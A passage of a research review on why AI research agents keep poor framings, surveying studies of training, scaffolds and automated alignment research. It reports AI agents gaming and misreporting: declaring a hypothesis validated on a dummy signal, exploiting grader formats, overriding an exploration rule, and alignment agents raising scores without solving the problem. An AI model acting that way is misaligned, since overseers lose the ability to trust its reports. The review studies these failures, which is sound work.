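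Reinforcement learning may therefore teach an agent to rescue a plan but not to choose a better one at the start. This would fit the shadow evaluations, where agents debugged their code well but framed the research badly. However, this evidence comes from a grid game and may not apply to research projects.

Studies also disagree about whether this training can teach a model to combine known skills in new ways. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that it can if the model has mastered each skill. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), however, a model that had learned only one-step programs solved at most 1% of two-step tasks after reinforcement learning, even with 64 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that models learned to solve longer chains of problems only if their earlier training had included short chains.

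*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results: the outcome depends on whether any of the model's attempts during training is a complete solution. In Qu's tests on three small models, mastering every separate skill wasn't always enough. Reinforcement learning worked much better after the models had seen some examples of the skills combined, because complete solutions then began to appear among their attempts.

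A larger experiment supports this explanation. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the score for 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points. When they also gave the models a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of the models' ability, the score rose by 9.8 points over the base models. The models got new methods from the teacher's solutions, and reinforcement learning made those methods reliable.

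Qu's explanation seems the best available, and it gives little reason to expect reframing, because a model will rarely propose a good new framing for an open question, and no program can mark it as correct when it does. The experiments used fairly small models, though. AI systems have also refuted two famous conjectures, so current training doesn't prevent every surprising idea.

Researchers could test whether training reduces the variety of framings a model proposes, and they wouldn't need to run a whole project to do it. They could ask the model the same research question in several hundred new sessions before reinforcement learning and several hundred after, and count how often each framing comes up. None of the sessions would contain an earlier plan, so any loss of variety would have to come from training.

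### Premises that come with the request

Developers also train models to follow instructions, which usually means answering the question as asked. If a request contains a mistaken assumption, an answer that accepts it may look more helpful than one that disputes it. An agent could then fail to abandon a framing its user supplied.

There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. Models that give trick answers to altered riddles also assume something the question doesn't say, but nobody asked them to. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, the model gave too much weight to a source that disagreed with it. It might do the same with a user's assumption, but they didn't test this. However, when Eulig gave agents a false claim, they rejected it once they had checked it against the data.

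Accepting a premise is also often correct, because the user may mean it as a firm requirement. An agent that can't tell should ask.

To test whether agents keep a false assumption out of deference to the user, researchers could put the same assumption, word for word, in the user's request, the agent's own plan or a note from another agent. If agents question it in the plan and the note but not in the request, they are deferring to the user. If they keep it wherever it appears, the more likely cause is that they find it plausible or simply that it is in the context.

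### The pull of familiar methods

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper with little human help. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans and evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude Code wrote and ran the code. Three attempts failed. The fourth tested a way of detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The resulting paper, on why the method fails, was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research with AI first authors.

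One of the failed projects needed software for the card game Hanabi. The coding agent kept installing a well-known package that nobody maintains any more. Even after it switched to the right one, it attributed unrelated errors to the new package and went back to the old one.

Another project, on planning under uncertainty, aimed to train a simulation of the environment together with a search through possible futures. The agents had recommended this as feasible within six hours on one GPU, but the training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. So Claude Code dropped the search, which was the original part of the idea, and used a standard technique called actor-critic instead. An evaluation agent noticed that the method no longer matched its name.

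In the third failed project, after an error in rebuilding an existing system, the agent made a series of simplifications when it should have looked for the bug.

Each time these agents abandoned a plan, they moved from an unusual method to a familiar one. That tendency gives an agent no reason to leave a first plan that is already familiar. It could therefore make agents drop unusual ideas too early and keep ordinary ones too long.

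Popular methods appear far more often than others in training text, and their failures are seldom written up. Trehan and Chopra quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found models too confident in existing methods and point out that mathematical papers rarely explain why an obvious strategy doesn't work.

Trehan and Chopra didn't count how often each failure occurred or test its cause. The coding models date from 2025, so they may not have known the newer software. Researchers could run a cleaner test by offering new agents two equally good and equally well-documented methods, one famous and one invented for the test, and making both fail once in the same way. If the agents give up the invented method sooner, familiarity is the likely reason, because they have no earlier plan to protect.

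### What a summary leaves out

Compaction tends to keep decisions and drop old tool outputs, so a plan can remain in context after the evidence against it is gone. Suppose each summary keeps the plan with probability 0.99 and a particular failed result with probability 0.8. After five summaries, the plan has a 95% chance of remaining and the failed result 33%.

Trehan and Chopra saw agents lose track of earlier decisions as their projects grew. The coding agent chose its own settings instead of looking up the ones in the plan. When writing the paper, the agent relied on recent files and lost track of the original idea, and the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation.

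*OdysseyArena* (2026) analysed 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview on long interactive tasks. In 38 of them the agent settled too early on a poor strategy, and in 27 it gathered useful evidence but later failed to find or use it. At least 18 runs must have had both problems, though the counts can't show whether one caused the other. Agents can also overlook evidence that is still in a long context, so summaries don't cause all of this forgetting.

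The problem gets worse when an error's symptoms appear late, because a summary may have already removed the step that caused them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

Losing text can also help. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting old turns made non-reasoning models less likely to repeat their errors. The effect depends on which text survives. Researchers could fork a run just before compaction and give the copies summaries of equal length that contain only the plan, only the failed results, or both. If adding the failed results to the plan is enough to make agents change course, forgetting those results was the problem. If agents change course only when the plan is missing, having the plan in the summary was what kept them following it.

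### Rewards for finishing, and a poor sense of time

When training rewards only correct answers, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this incentive to guess in standard training. Research agents may face a similar incentive to stay with their first plan. A complete paper on a weak idea can earn some credit, while half a paper on a better idea earns little, so starting again looks risky even when it would be better.

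Trehan and Chopra's agents often declared success too early. One reported that its hypothesis was "successfully validated" when the experiment had produced only a dummy reward signal. The evaluation agents missed such problems because they read the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra blame training that rewards models for being agreeable, a plausible explanation that they didn't test. An agent that reads its own optimistic reports could make the same mistake without that training.

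Agents also judge time badly. Claude Code treated slow training runs as errors to fix, although training a model often takes hours. Both main agents in the shadow evaluations stopped with much of their token budget unused.

Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that training affects how well agents use their budget of turns. Their trained agents' advantage over the base model shrank when the agents had fewer turns than usual, and on some tasks the base model did better. When the researchers varied the turn limit during training, the agents improved across a range of limits. These tasks had a limited number of turns, so it is unclear whether the same training would help an agent plan a week of work.

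Researchers could separate the effects of the required paper and the deadline by varying them independently. Some forked copies of the agent would have to submit a paper, while others could earn the same credit for a well-argued recommendation to change approach. Half of each group would get twice as much time. If more agents reconsider when they can recommend a change, the demand for a paper was holding them back. If more reconsider when they have extra time, the deadline was holding them back.

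### Which causes better models may remove

Some of these problems are shrinking. Reasoning made models much less likely to copy errors from their history, and newer models take better notes in Epoch AI's card game. An agent that looks up current documentation has less reason to install outdated software. Longer contexts would postpone compaction. Developers can also train agents to work with summaries of their own tool use, as *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

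The loss of rare methods is less likely to go away by itself, because it comes from what the training rewards. Training that maximises a model's average score does little to preserve a method that usually fails, even if it is the only one that works on certain problems. A stronger model may start with more methods, but the same reward applies to it. Zhou's remedy keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems the base model failed in all eight sample attempts. This raised the score to 29.0% for one attempt and 73.0% for 256 attempts, both better than ordinary training achieved, but it only preserves methods that the base model already had.

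To stop agents from accepting premises and rushing to finish, developers probably also need a new training target that rewards questioning an assumption or stopping a bad project. It is hard to tell when the agent was right to do so, because an abandoned project leaves no answer to check. Developers could build tasks where they already know of a hidden dead end and a better approach. They would also need many tasks where the first plan is sound, or agents might learn to restart whenever a task looks like a test.

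## Which changes to the agent's design help

Model developers control what training rewards, but anyone who runs an agent can change its scaffold. Adding an instruction may not be enough, because the agents in the shadow evaluations overrode their rule on exploration time. Researchers have therefore built remedies into the software. Ríos-García and colleagues attributed very little of their agents' success to the scaffold, but they compared only two simple scaffolds, so these remedies need to be judged on their own tests.

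### Records that the agent cannot rewrite

An agent that has lost track of its prediction can't notice that the prediction was wrong. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) addresses this with the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. After an experiment, it attaches the result as evidence, certifies that the method was sound, and states a new probability with its reasons. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below. The agent can shelve hypotheses in between, and the log keeps every entry.

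They tested the protocol on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, GPT-5.5 gave a textbook mechanism a 50% chance and lowered it to 14% after testing. It then refined the idea, gave the new version 58%, and lowered that to 18%. These refutations turned the search towards an exception that became part of the final rule.

Takahara and Mizoguchi compared three runs of an agent using the protocol with three runs of an ordinary planning agent using the same model. The planning agent spent 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, evidence led directly to a belief update 78% of the time. The way updates were counted partly explains this difference. The analysis counts an update whenever the agent attaches evidence that changes a probability, and the planning agent had no tool for doing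 that. The comparison also didn't measure how good the agents' answers were.

The recorded probabilities are the agent's own estimates. It never overturned a hypothesis to which it had given an initial probability above 0.7, which could mean that it judged well or that it didn't test the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. Hypotheses made by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support. The protocol also doesn't cover assumptions that the agent never registers, which probably include most framing assumptions.

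*An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep a stricter record. They designed navigation systems for a simulated four-legged robot, which trained among scattered obstacles and was then tested among denser ones. An earlier version of the system had drifted into refining its best design. In the new version, the agent fills in a card before each experiment with its reason for running it, its prediction and the result that would refute that prediction, and these entries lock when the experiment starts. One design raised the score by 2.6 points, but the agent recorded a refutation because the card had required a gain of 3.

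The agent produced its best trained system after two of its hypotheses about how to improve a "student" network were refuted. The student learned by imitating an expert program. After the two failures, the agent examined the demonstrations and found that the expert never moved sideways in about 8.65 million frames, so the student could not learn to sidestep. The agent changed the expert and retrained the student, which scored 91.0, compared with 78.7 for the baseline. This is close to a reframing because the agent shifted from improving the student to looking for faults in the expert, although the project's rules explicitly allowed new demonstrations.

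Zhang and colleagues used the cards in both versions of the system they compared, so it's hard to tell how much the cards contributed. Only one version had an "oracle", a program that stores a researcher's preferences and advises the agents on what to try. Both versions refuted about three quarters of their hypotheses, and neither was clearly ahead on score. But only the version with the oracle tried adjusting the robot's behaviour after training, which gave the highest score. The researcher's stored preferences already listed that approach, so the idea came from a person. Different researchers also ran the two versions, which could explain some of the difference.

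A record also has to reach the agents that need it. Without the oracle, agents on about seven lines of research separately discovered the fault in the expert before any of them acted on it.

### Search that keeps rival ideas alive

A simple way to stop an agent from returning to the same problem is to lower its priority after each attempt. *Pro² Agent* (2026) ranks hypotheses by

b / (N + 1),

where b is the agent's belief in the hypothesis and N is the number of earlier attempts on the same problem. A hypothesis with a belief of 0.8 falls to 0.2 after three attempts on its problem, behind an untried rival with a belief of 0.3. The rule spreads attempts across problems that the agent has already listed.

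*Organon* (2026) describes an agent that repaired its own search rule while working on a programming contest problem. The rule had put about 90% of its weight on the best candidate so far. Later, six of eight attempts went to a cluster of nearly identical candidates, while the one attempt outside the cluster produced the largest gain of the run. The agent added a separate mode for exploring neglected directions, then found in its log that a parsing error had disabled part of this mode and fixed the error. This is a single run, but it shows that an agent can notice lock-in when the pattern is visible in its log.

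AutoDiscovery, from Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, has no target score. It receives a dataset and looks for hypotheses whose results change the model's mind. The measure is Bayesian surprise, the divergence between the model's belief after an experiment and its belief before:

surprise = D_KL( P(θ | result) ‖ P(θ) ).

Here θ is the probability that the data supports the hypothesis, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The system estimates the first belief by querying the model n times on whether the hypothesis is true. If k answers are yes, the belief is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). After the experiment, the system queries the model n more times and adds the new answers to the old ones.

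Suppose n is 10, and eight of the model's ten answers are yes before the experiment but only one of ten is yes after it. The belief moves from Beta(9, 3), with an average of 0.75, to Beta(10, 12), with an average of 0.45. The surprise is about 2.4, and it counts because the average has crossed 0.5. If all ten later answers had been yes, the initial belief would only have grown stronger, so the result would not have counted.

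AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results above it. To choose which branch to extend, it adds each branch's rate of surprises to a bonus for branches with few visits, much like the UCB rule for bandits. The bonus lets it return to a branch that produced few surprises at first.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the search with GPT-4o on 21 datasets, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. It found 5% to 29% more results that counted as surprising than the alternatives, which included independent sampling and always following the best branch. People with advanced science degrees agreed that 67% of these results were surprising. When the search instead used the model's stated surprise as the reward, the figure was 11%.

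Surprising results weren't more interesting, though. The same kind of raters gave them an average interest score of 0.73, compared with 0.76 for results from the other reward. Bayesian surprise is good at finding where the model's predictions are wrong, but it doesn't measure whether those errors matter. The search also stays within the dataset a person supplied.

PiEvo comes closer to changing a framing. In this method, from Pu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization*, the agent works under a principle that limits which designs seem worth proposing. One such principle holds that tightly wound microscopic helices are best at distinguishing left- from right-handed light. Each principle has a statistical model that predicts the result of an experiment, with average μ and variance σ². The system then gives the actual result y an anomaly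 score:

S = 1 − exp( −|y − μ| / √(σ² + σ²_noise) ).

PiEvo scores each result by its distance from the prediction: a result half a standard deviation away scores 0.39, and one three standard deviations away scores 0.95. When scores exceed a threshold, the model proposes a new principle that would explain the anomalies. PiEvo then recalculates the probability of every principle from the whole history, so the new principle has to fit the old results as well.

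Pu and colleagues gave each method 24 trials on each of four design problems and measured its best design against a reference value. PiEvo averaged 91% of that value with one language model and 93% with another. PiFlow, which keeps its principles fixed, averaged 70% and 71%. Most of the gain came from designing bioactive molecules, where PiEvo beat the reference value by about half. On superconductors, it beat PiFlow by about three points with one model and half a point with the other.

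PiEvo also picks experiments partly for how much they would reveal about its principles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revising those principles. Still, unlike most scaffolds, it has a rule for deciding when anomalies count against a whole family of hypotheses. It can replace the agent's theory of what works, but the property to maximise and the permitted designs stay the same.

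### Restarts and shorter contexts

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for an agent to continue after a failure, using 82 engineering assignments. Each time the agent submitted its work, it learned the first requirement it had not met. One group continued from where it was. Another restarted with the original files, plus notes from its earlier attempts. The third used AgentRewind, which lets the agent choose an earlier checkpoint, restores the files and context from that point, and adds notes about the abandoned attempt, such as hypotheses the agent has ruled out.

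With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, success rates levelled off earliest for agents that continued the same attempt. Restarting raised the final success rate on both models, and rewinding raised it further. This is good evidence that continuing eventually stops helping. But restarting also undid any damage to the files, and the restarted agent still read notes from the old attempt, so the gain from restarting may have had little to do with no longer seeing the old text.

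Other studies change only the context. *CarryOn* (2026) selects what an agent sees at each step in tasks such as office work and customer support. Agents succeeded 75.7% of the time, 13.3 percentage points more than with their full history. Results are less consistent in *Continuous Context Management* (2026), where the agent replaces its history with an updated memory at every turn. After training on a shopping task, the smaller of two models did better with this memory than with its full history, but the larger one didn't. Agents can therefore often manage without most of their old text. Neither study tested whether removing that text leads agents to a new approach.

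A reset can also leave the old plan in place. The template in *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) clears the conversation and gives the agent its own summary, with the instruction to "Trust it and continue forward". That is sensible when the plan is good and the only problem is a full context. An agent with a bad plan should restart from only the original question and the raw results. None of these studies tested such a restart on an open research question.

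### A separate agent that proposes a new framing

*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) combines a restart with a prompt to question an assumption. The main agent writes programs that find DNA motifs, the short patterns where certain proteins bind. It has to state a hypothesis, predict its score, write the code, and explain any gap between the prediction and the result. After several attempts in a row without improvement, a "Kuhn agent" (named after Thomas Kuhn, who wrote about scientific revolutions) takes a turn. It runs on the same model but isn't given the history of experiments. The scaffold gives it an assumption to question and an idea from another field to draw on, such as how buildings survive the failure of one part.

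The system produced a program that scored 0.842 across 132 datasets, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. It also ran 11 times faster. Smith then tested whether the scientific method was responsible for these results in a preregistered experiment. He ran ten versions of the loop, most of them missing some part of the method, ten times each with 15 attempts per run. He compared them with drawing 15 programs from the same model in separate sessions and keeping the best one.

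Seven of the ten versions failed to beat this repeated sampling. The full version averaged 0.80, compared with an expected 0.85 for sampling, and used 7 to 8 times as many tokens. The best version, a minimal loop that gave the agent little more than the problem, the scoring interface and its last attempt, scored 0.89. Its lead disappeared on 53 datasets not used in the search, where the best programs from the minimal loop, the full loop and plain sampling scored 0.874, 0.877 and 0.876.

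Smith concludes that such agents sample and recombine what they learned in training and don't reason beyond it. That is a lot to infer from one model, GLM-4.7, on one problem with well-known methods. But the experiment does show that requiring an agent to follow the formal steps of science can slow it down without improving its results.

The study provides less evidence about the Kuhn agent. Smith calls it unnecessary, but none of the ten versions removed only that agent. The closest he came to testing this was three runs in which he added text about new paradigms to a different search program, CodeEvolve. One run produced the best program in the study, which scored 0.882 on the unused datasets, while the other two scored 0.805 and 0.702. Perhaps a new framing mainly makes the results more varied, though three runs are too few to establish that. The best of the three also had the lowest score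 on the small benchmark that guided the search, so an agent choosing between them by that score would have discarded it.

### The selection problem

Proposing a better idea helps only if the agent can tell that it is better. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Resolution Hypothesis* that self-improving agents often stall because their scores are too noisy to pick out the good changes. These agents rewrite their own prompts, skills (written instructions for a kind of task) or scaffolds and keep the changes that score higher.

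To find out whether good changes existed, researchers had a model write 100 skills and ran each one 16 times on each of ten new tasks. A randomly chosen skill succeeded 49.2% of the time on average, while the best skill for each task succeeded 61.8% of the time. Much of that gain was luck in picking the highest of 100 noisy scores, but a real advantage of about 3.3 points remained after allowing for this.

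The agents couldn't reliably tell which skills were better. In a second pool of 100 skills, choosing between two skills by their score on one run picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that read the full record of the run did no better (45% to 49%). Mistakes also accumulated over repeated rounds. The agents' own scores showed gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but careful re-testing showed changes ranging from a 0.4-point gain to a 3.2-point loss.

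A standard formula gives the number of runs needed to compare two methods reliably:

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²).

Δ is the true difference between the methods, τ is the variation between separate runs of a method, and σ is the noise in scoring its result. The constants are chosen to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 3.4 points and a combined standard deviation of 4.1, each method needs 23 runs, but most papers report only one.

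Large improvements are easier to detect, but many came from shortcuts. Zeng and colleagues took the largest gains in published and new experiments and looked for the one instruction most responsible for each. Adding that sentence to the original agent recovered a median of 90% of the gain, often because it put answers in the format the grader accepted. When they repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

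The hypothesis is that agents are limited by how well they select candidates rather than by how well they propose them. These two limits are hard to separate, because bigger improvements could be identified even with noisier scores. The candidates were also tested on only one benchmark. Searches that score a program the same way every time have made steadier progress, which fits the hypothesis.

Research framings are probably harder to select than skills. An agent can run a skill 16 times in an afternoon, but it may run only one or two quick experiments on a new framing before it has to decide. If it proposed ten framings and gave each a single weak test, its choice would be close to random. With a fixed budget, it may do better to propose three and test them properly.

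### Sampling more ideas and investigating

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that most remedies of this kind don't improve the agent's understanding of what it is studying, which is what matters in research. The model's weights stay the same while the agent runs, so a higher temperature, more samples or a search tree changes only which outputs the agent draws from the model.

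In their account, a curious agent must predict how the world will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions for what they will teach it, and keep what it learned after its context is gone. For open-ended research, it must also choose the question. An agent studying a new material is investigating in this sense if it keeps several rival hypotheses, works out what each predicts, and runs the experiment on which they disagree most, but not if it generates many hypotheses and tests them in any order.

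Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept that a model's predictions improve as results build up in its context. But they argue that this improvement doesn't by itself guide the choice of experiment, and that it is lost when the results are removed from the context. They propose testing the second point by checking whether the agent's predictions stay accurate after a reset that keeps its stored knowledge and get worse after one that wipes that too.

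Amayuelas and colleagues present an argument without experiments, but Smith's agents showed the failure they describe. The agents went through the steps of an investigation without getting better at predicting the outcome. In the versions that required a forecast, the actual score fell within the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and this didn't improve during a run. Plain sampling matched or beat most of the loops that imitated an investigation, but this doesn't necessarily count against the argument, since the agents in those loops weren't learning to predict.

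How long a test takes also matters. When each attempt can be scored quickly and reliably, few methods do better than drawing many samples and keeping the best. An agent whose experiments take a day each has to choose the ones it expects to learn the most from. AutoDiscovery does this to some extent, and Amayuelas and colleagues count it among the few systems whose next step depends on what they expect to learn.

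### Which designs could change the framing

In the hospital example, the agent looked for an alarm only inside the prediction model and missed the nurse's weekly check of patients. The table gives a judgement of whether each design could have added the nurse's check to the agent's options.

| Design | Could it add the nurse's check? |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis Evolution Protocol or experiment cards | Only if the agent writes down its assumption about the model as something to test |
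| AutoDiscovery | No, because it searches for patterns in the data it already has |
| PiEvo | Only if the permitted designs include checking patients |
| Restart | Perhaps, if the notes leave out the old plan |
| Kuhn agent | Yes, if it questions the right assumption |
| More samples | Yes, if the model ever proposes the check unprompted |

The first three changes mainly improve the search within a framing, although PiEvo can replace part of one. The last three could bring in a new framing, but nobody has yet shown that they do so reliably on an open question. The changes might work better in combination. A rule like PiEvo's could trigger a new session when there are too many anomalies, and that session could propose other framings from the question and the raw results. The agent would still need enough budget left to test the nurse's check as carefully as it tested its internal signals.

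## What happened when agents did alignment research

Another way to bring new options into a search is seeding, or giving each agent a different starting direction. Researchers have tested it on whole research problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. Human alignment researchers are scarce, and AI companies hope that agents called automated alignment researchers can take over much of their work. A bad framing could do unusual harm here because the results may decide whether a company releases a powerful new system.

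### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by letting a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak teacher labels the training examples, often wrongly, and the strong student learns from those labels. The measure of success is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

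PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had set nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents to work on this problem. The student had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 hours of combined working time at a cost of roughly $18,000.

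The comparison is somewhat biased towards the agents. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. The agents could also check their score on the test data as often as they liked, so some of the gain may come from picking lucky results. Some agents found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

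### How a team loses variety

Each of the nine agents had started from a different, deliberately vague direction. One direction was to try interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. A second team of nine got no directions, and its agents soon converged on similar ideas, mostly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic, this team reached almost three times the human baseline, but it improved more slowly than the first team and finished lower.

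To measure variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of methods. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the ideas that the team was pursuing at each moment:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i. If a team uses all eleven families equally, H is log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits. If 80% of its ideas are in one family and 10% in each of two others, then

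H = 0.8 × 0.32 + 2 × 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.92 bits.

2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally used families. The second team has three families, but its variety is equivalent to only 1.9 equally used ones. Nine agents with one idea each can cover at most nine of the eleven families at once, so the highest possible H at any moment is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits.

The unseeded team's entropy fell quickly, which Wen and colleagues call entropy collapse, while the seeded team's stayed higher. This is good evidence that agents running on the same model tend to have the same first ideas. But the study had only one team of each kind, so some of the difference in their scores may be due to luck. Another limitation is that entropy over method families measures variety among hypotheses. Both teams kept the same question and measure of success, so even with maximum entropy, all the agents on a team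 could have shared one framing.

During development, vague directions worked better than specific ones. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents that started from this pool made much less progress. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Agents that had committed to one of them wasted computing power by continuing after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have switched to something else.

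A fixed workflow also did worse than no workflow, because it made agents run full experiments before they had done a small test of the assumption behind an idea. This fits Smith's finding that a minimal loop beat one that imitated the scientific method. Wen and colleagues describe these as patterns across many development runs that they didn't check at full scale.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

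The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging whether answers in maths and in programming were correct. They adjusted settings but didn't change the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code. It relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much less accurate for code.

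The maths result is better evidence of a real advance than the original 0.97, because the agents hadn't spent five days raising their score on it. When the researchers tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the score rose by only half a point, which is within the noise.

According to Anthropic's summary, this was the agents' most effective method. But Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested in production. They suspect that their way of getting the model's opinion of each reply was too crude. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used to develop them. This seems the more important warning, because an agent that tunes one method for days has little reason to find out which of those features the method depends on.

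### Ten alignment failures

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems. It included ten ways a model can misbehave, among them deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small open model.

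Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, wrote up a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It then posted its score on a leaderboard that all five agents could see. Every attempt began in a new session, with a memory file of what the agent had already tried. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, then its score is

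(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.34,

compared with an ordinary average of 0.47. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always reduced the failure in Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to provoke bad behaviour in another through invented scenarios.

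For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety submitted ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the research team implemented the ideas for them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts, and the people couldn't see a score and try again. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison and suggest that people could refine what the agents find.

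### Agents that converged on the published method

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes the methods the agents proposed. For each failure, one kind of training dominated, usually the one that dominates the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

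On two of the ten failures, agents did switch from these methods to another kind of training about halfway through, once it had started to score better. People also had some of the same ideas as the agents. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both centered on training the model to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. Some of the convergence may therefore reflect what currently works.

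Chen and colleagues also compared variety with progress. In the ten failed runs, agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, and variety drifted down slightly. They conclude that the exploratory phase is the productive part of a run. This reading is generous, because variety stayed fairly flat on average and early gains are easier to make in almost any search.

A better test came from two extra experiments, in which an agent could train a method only if another model rated it surprising enough. These runs scored as well as ordinary runs on power seeking and better on sycophancy. In the Petri audits, the unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. So the agents could find good methods outside their usual range when pushed, though two experiments are too few to tell how often.

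### Seeds that stopped mattering

Chen and colleagues then started 30 runs by giving the agents one human researcher's idea and telling them to implement it faithfully, improve it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better after a fair try. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

A separate experiment on jailbreaks compared three kinds of team, because giving every agent the same idea isn't seeding in the sense used here. In one kind the agents got no human idea, in another all five agents got the same idea, and in the third each agent got a different idea. Each kind ran seven times.

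The teams with five different ideas started out more varied, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams with a shared idea. The maximum for the eight families was 3 bits. But the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits. Chen and colleagues calculated entropy over eleven methods at a time, and 0.4 bits is roughly the entropy when ten of the eleven come from one family. The final scores were too close to separate the three kinds of team, though the teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead.

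### Why the two studies disagree about seeding

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Weak-to-strong supervision | Jailbreaks |
| Seed | A vague direction | A detailed human proposal |
| Starting material | Code for known methods | A shared survey of the literature |
| Agents in a team | Nine | Five |
| Teams of each kind | One | Seven |
| Effect on variety | Prevented early collapse | Gone after about 20 methods |
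| Effect on final score | Higher | None detected |

The number of teams could explain much of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues repeated each condition seven times, so their result on jailbreaks is less likely to be a fluke. In other tests of their system, repeating a condition could change the score by more than the differences they were trying to measure. If Wen and colleagues' teams varied as much, a second pair of teams might have given a smaller gap.

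The seeds also differed in how specific they were. A vague direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves room for many methods, so an agent can follow it for days. A detailed proposal gives the agent one method to test. Once the agent has a score and a rival on the leaderboard has a better one, it has good reason to copy the rival. Wen and colleagues also had trouble with specific ideas, which fits this explanation, although Claude wrote those ideas and human experts wrote the ones in the later study.

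The literature survey may have partly served as seeding, since it showed all agents a range of methods before they began. The problem matters too, because if one family of methods is best for jailbreaks in a small model, a good search should end there wherever it starts. A team working on a less familiar problem could lose more by converging early.

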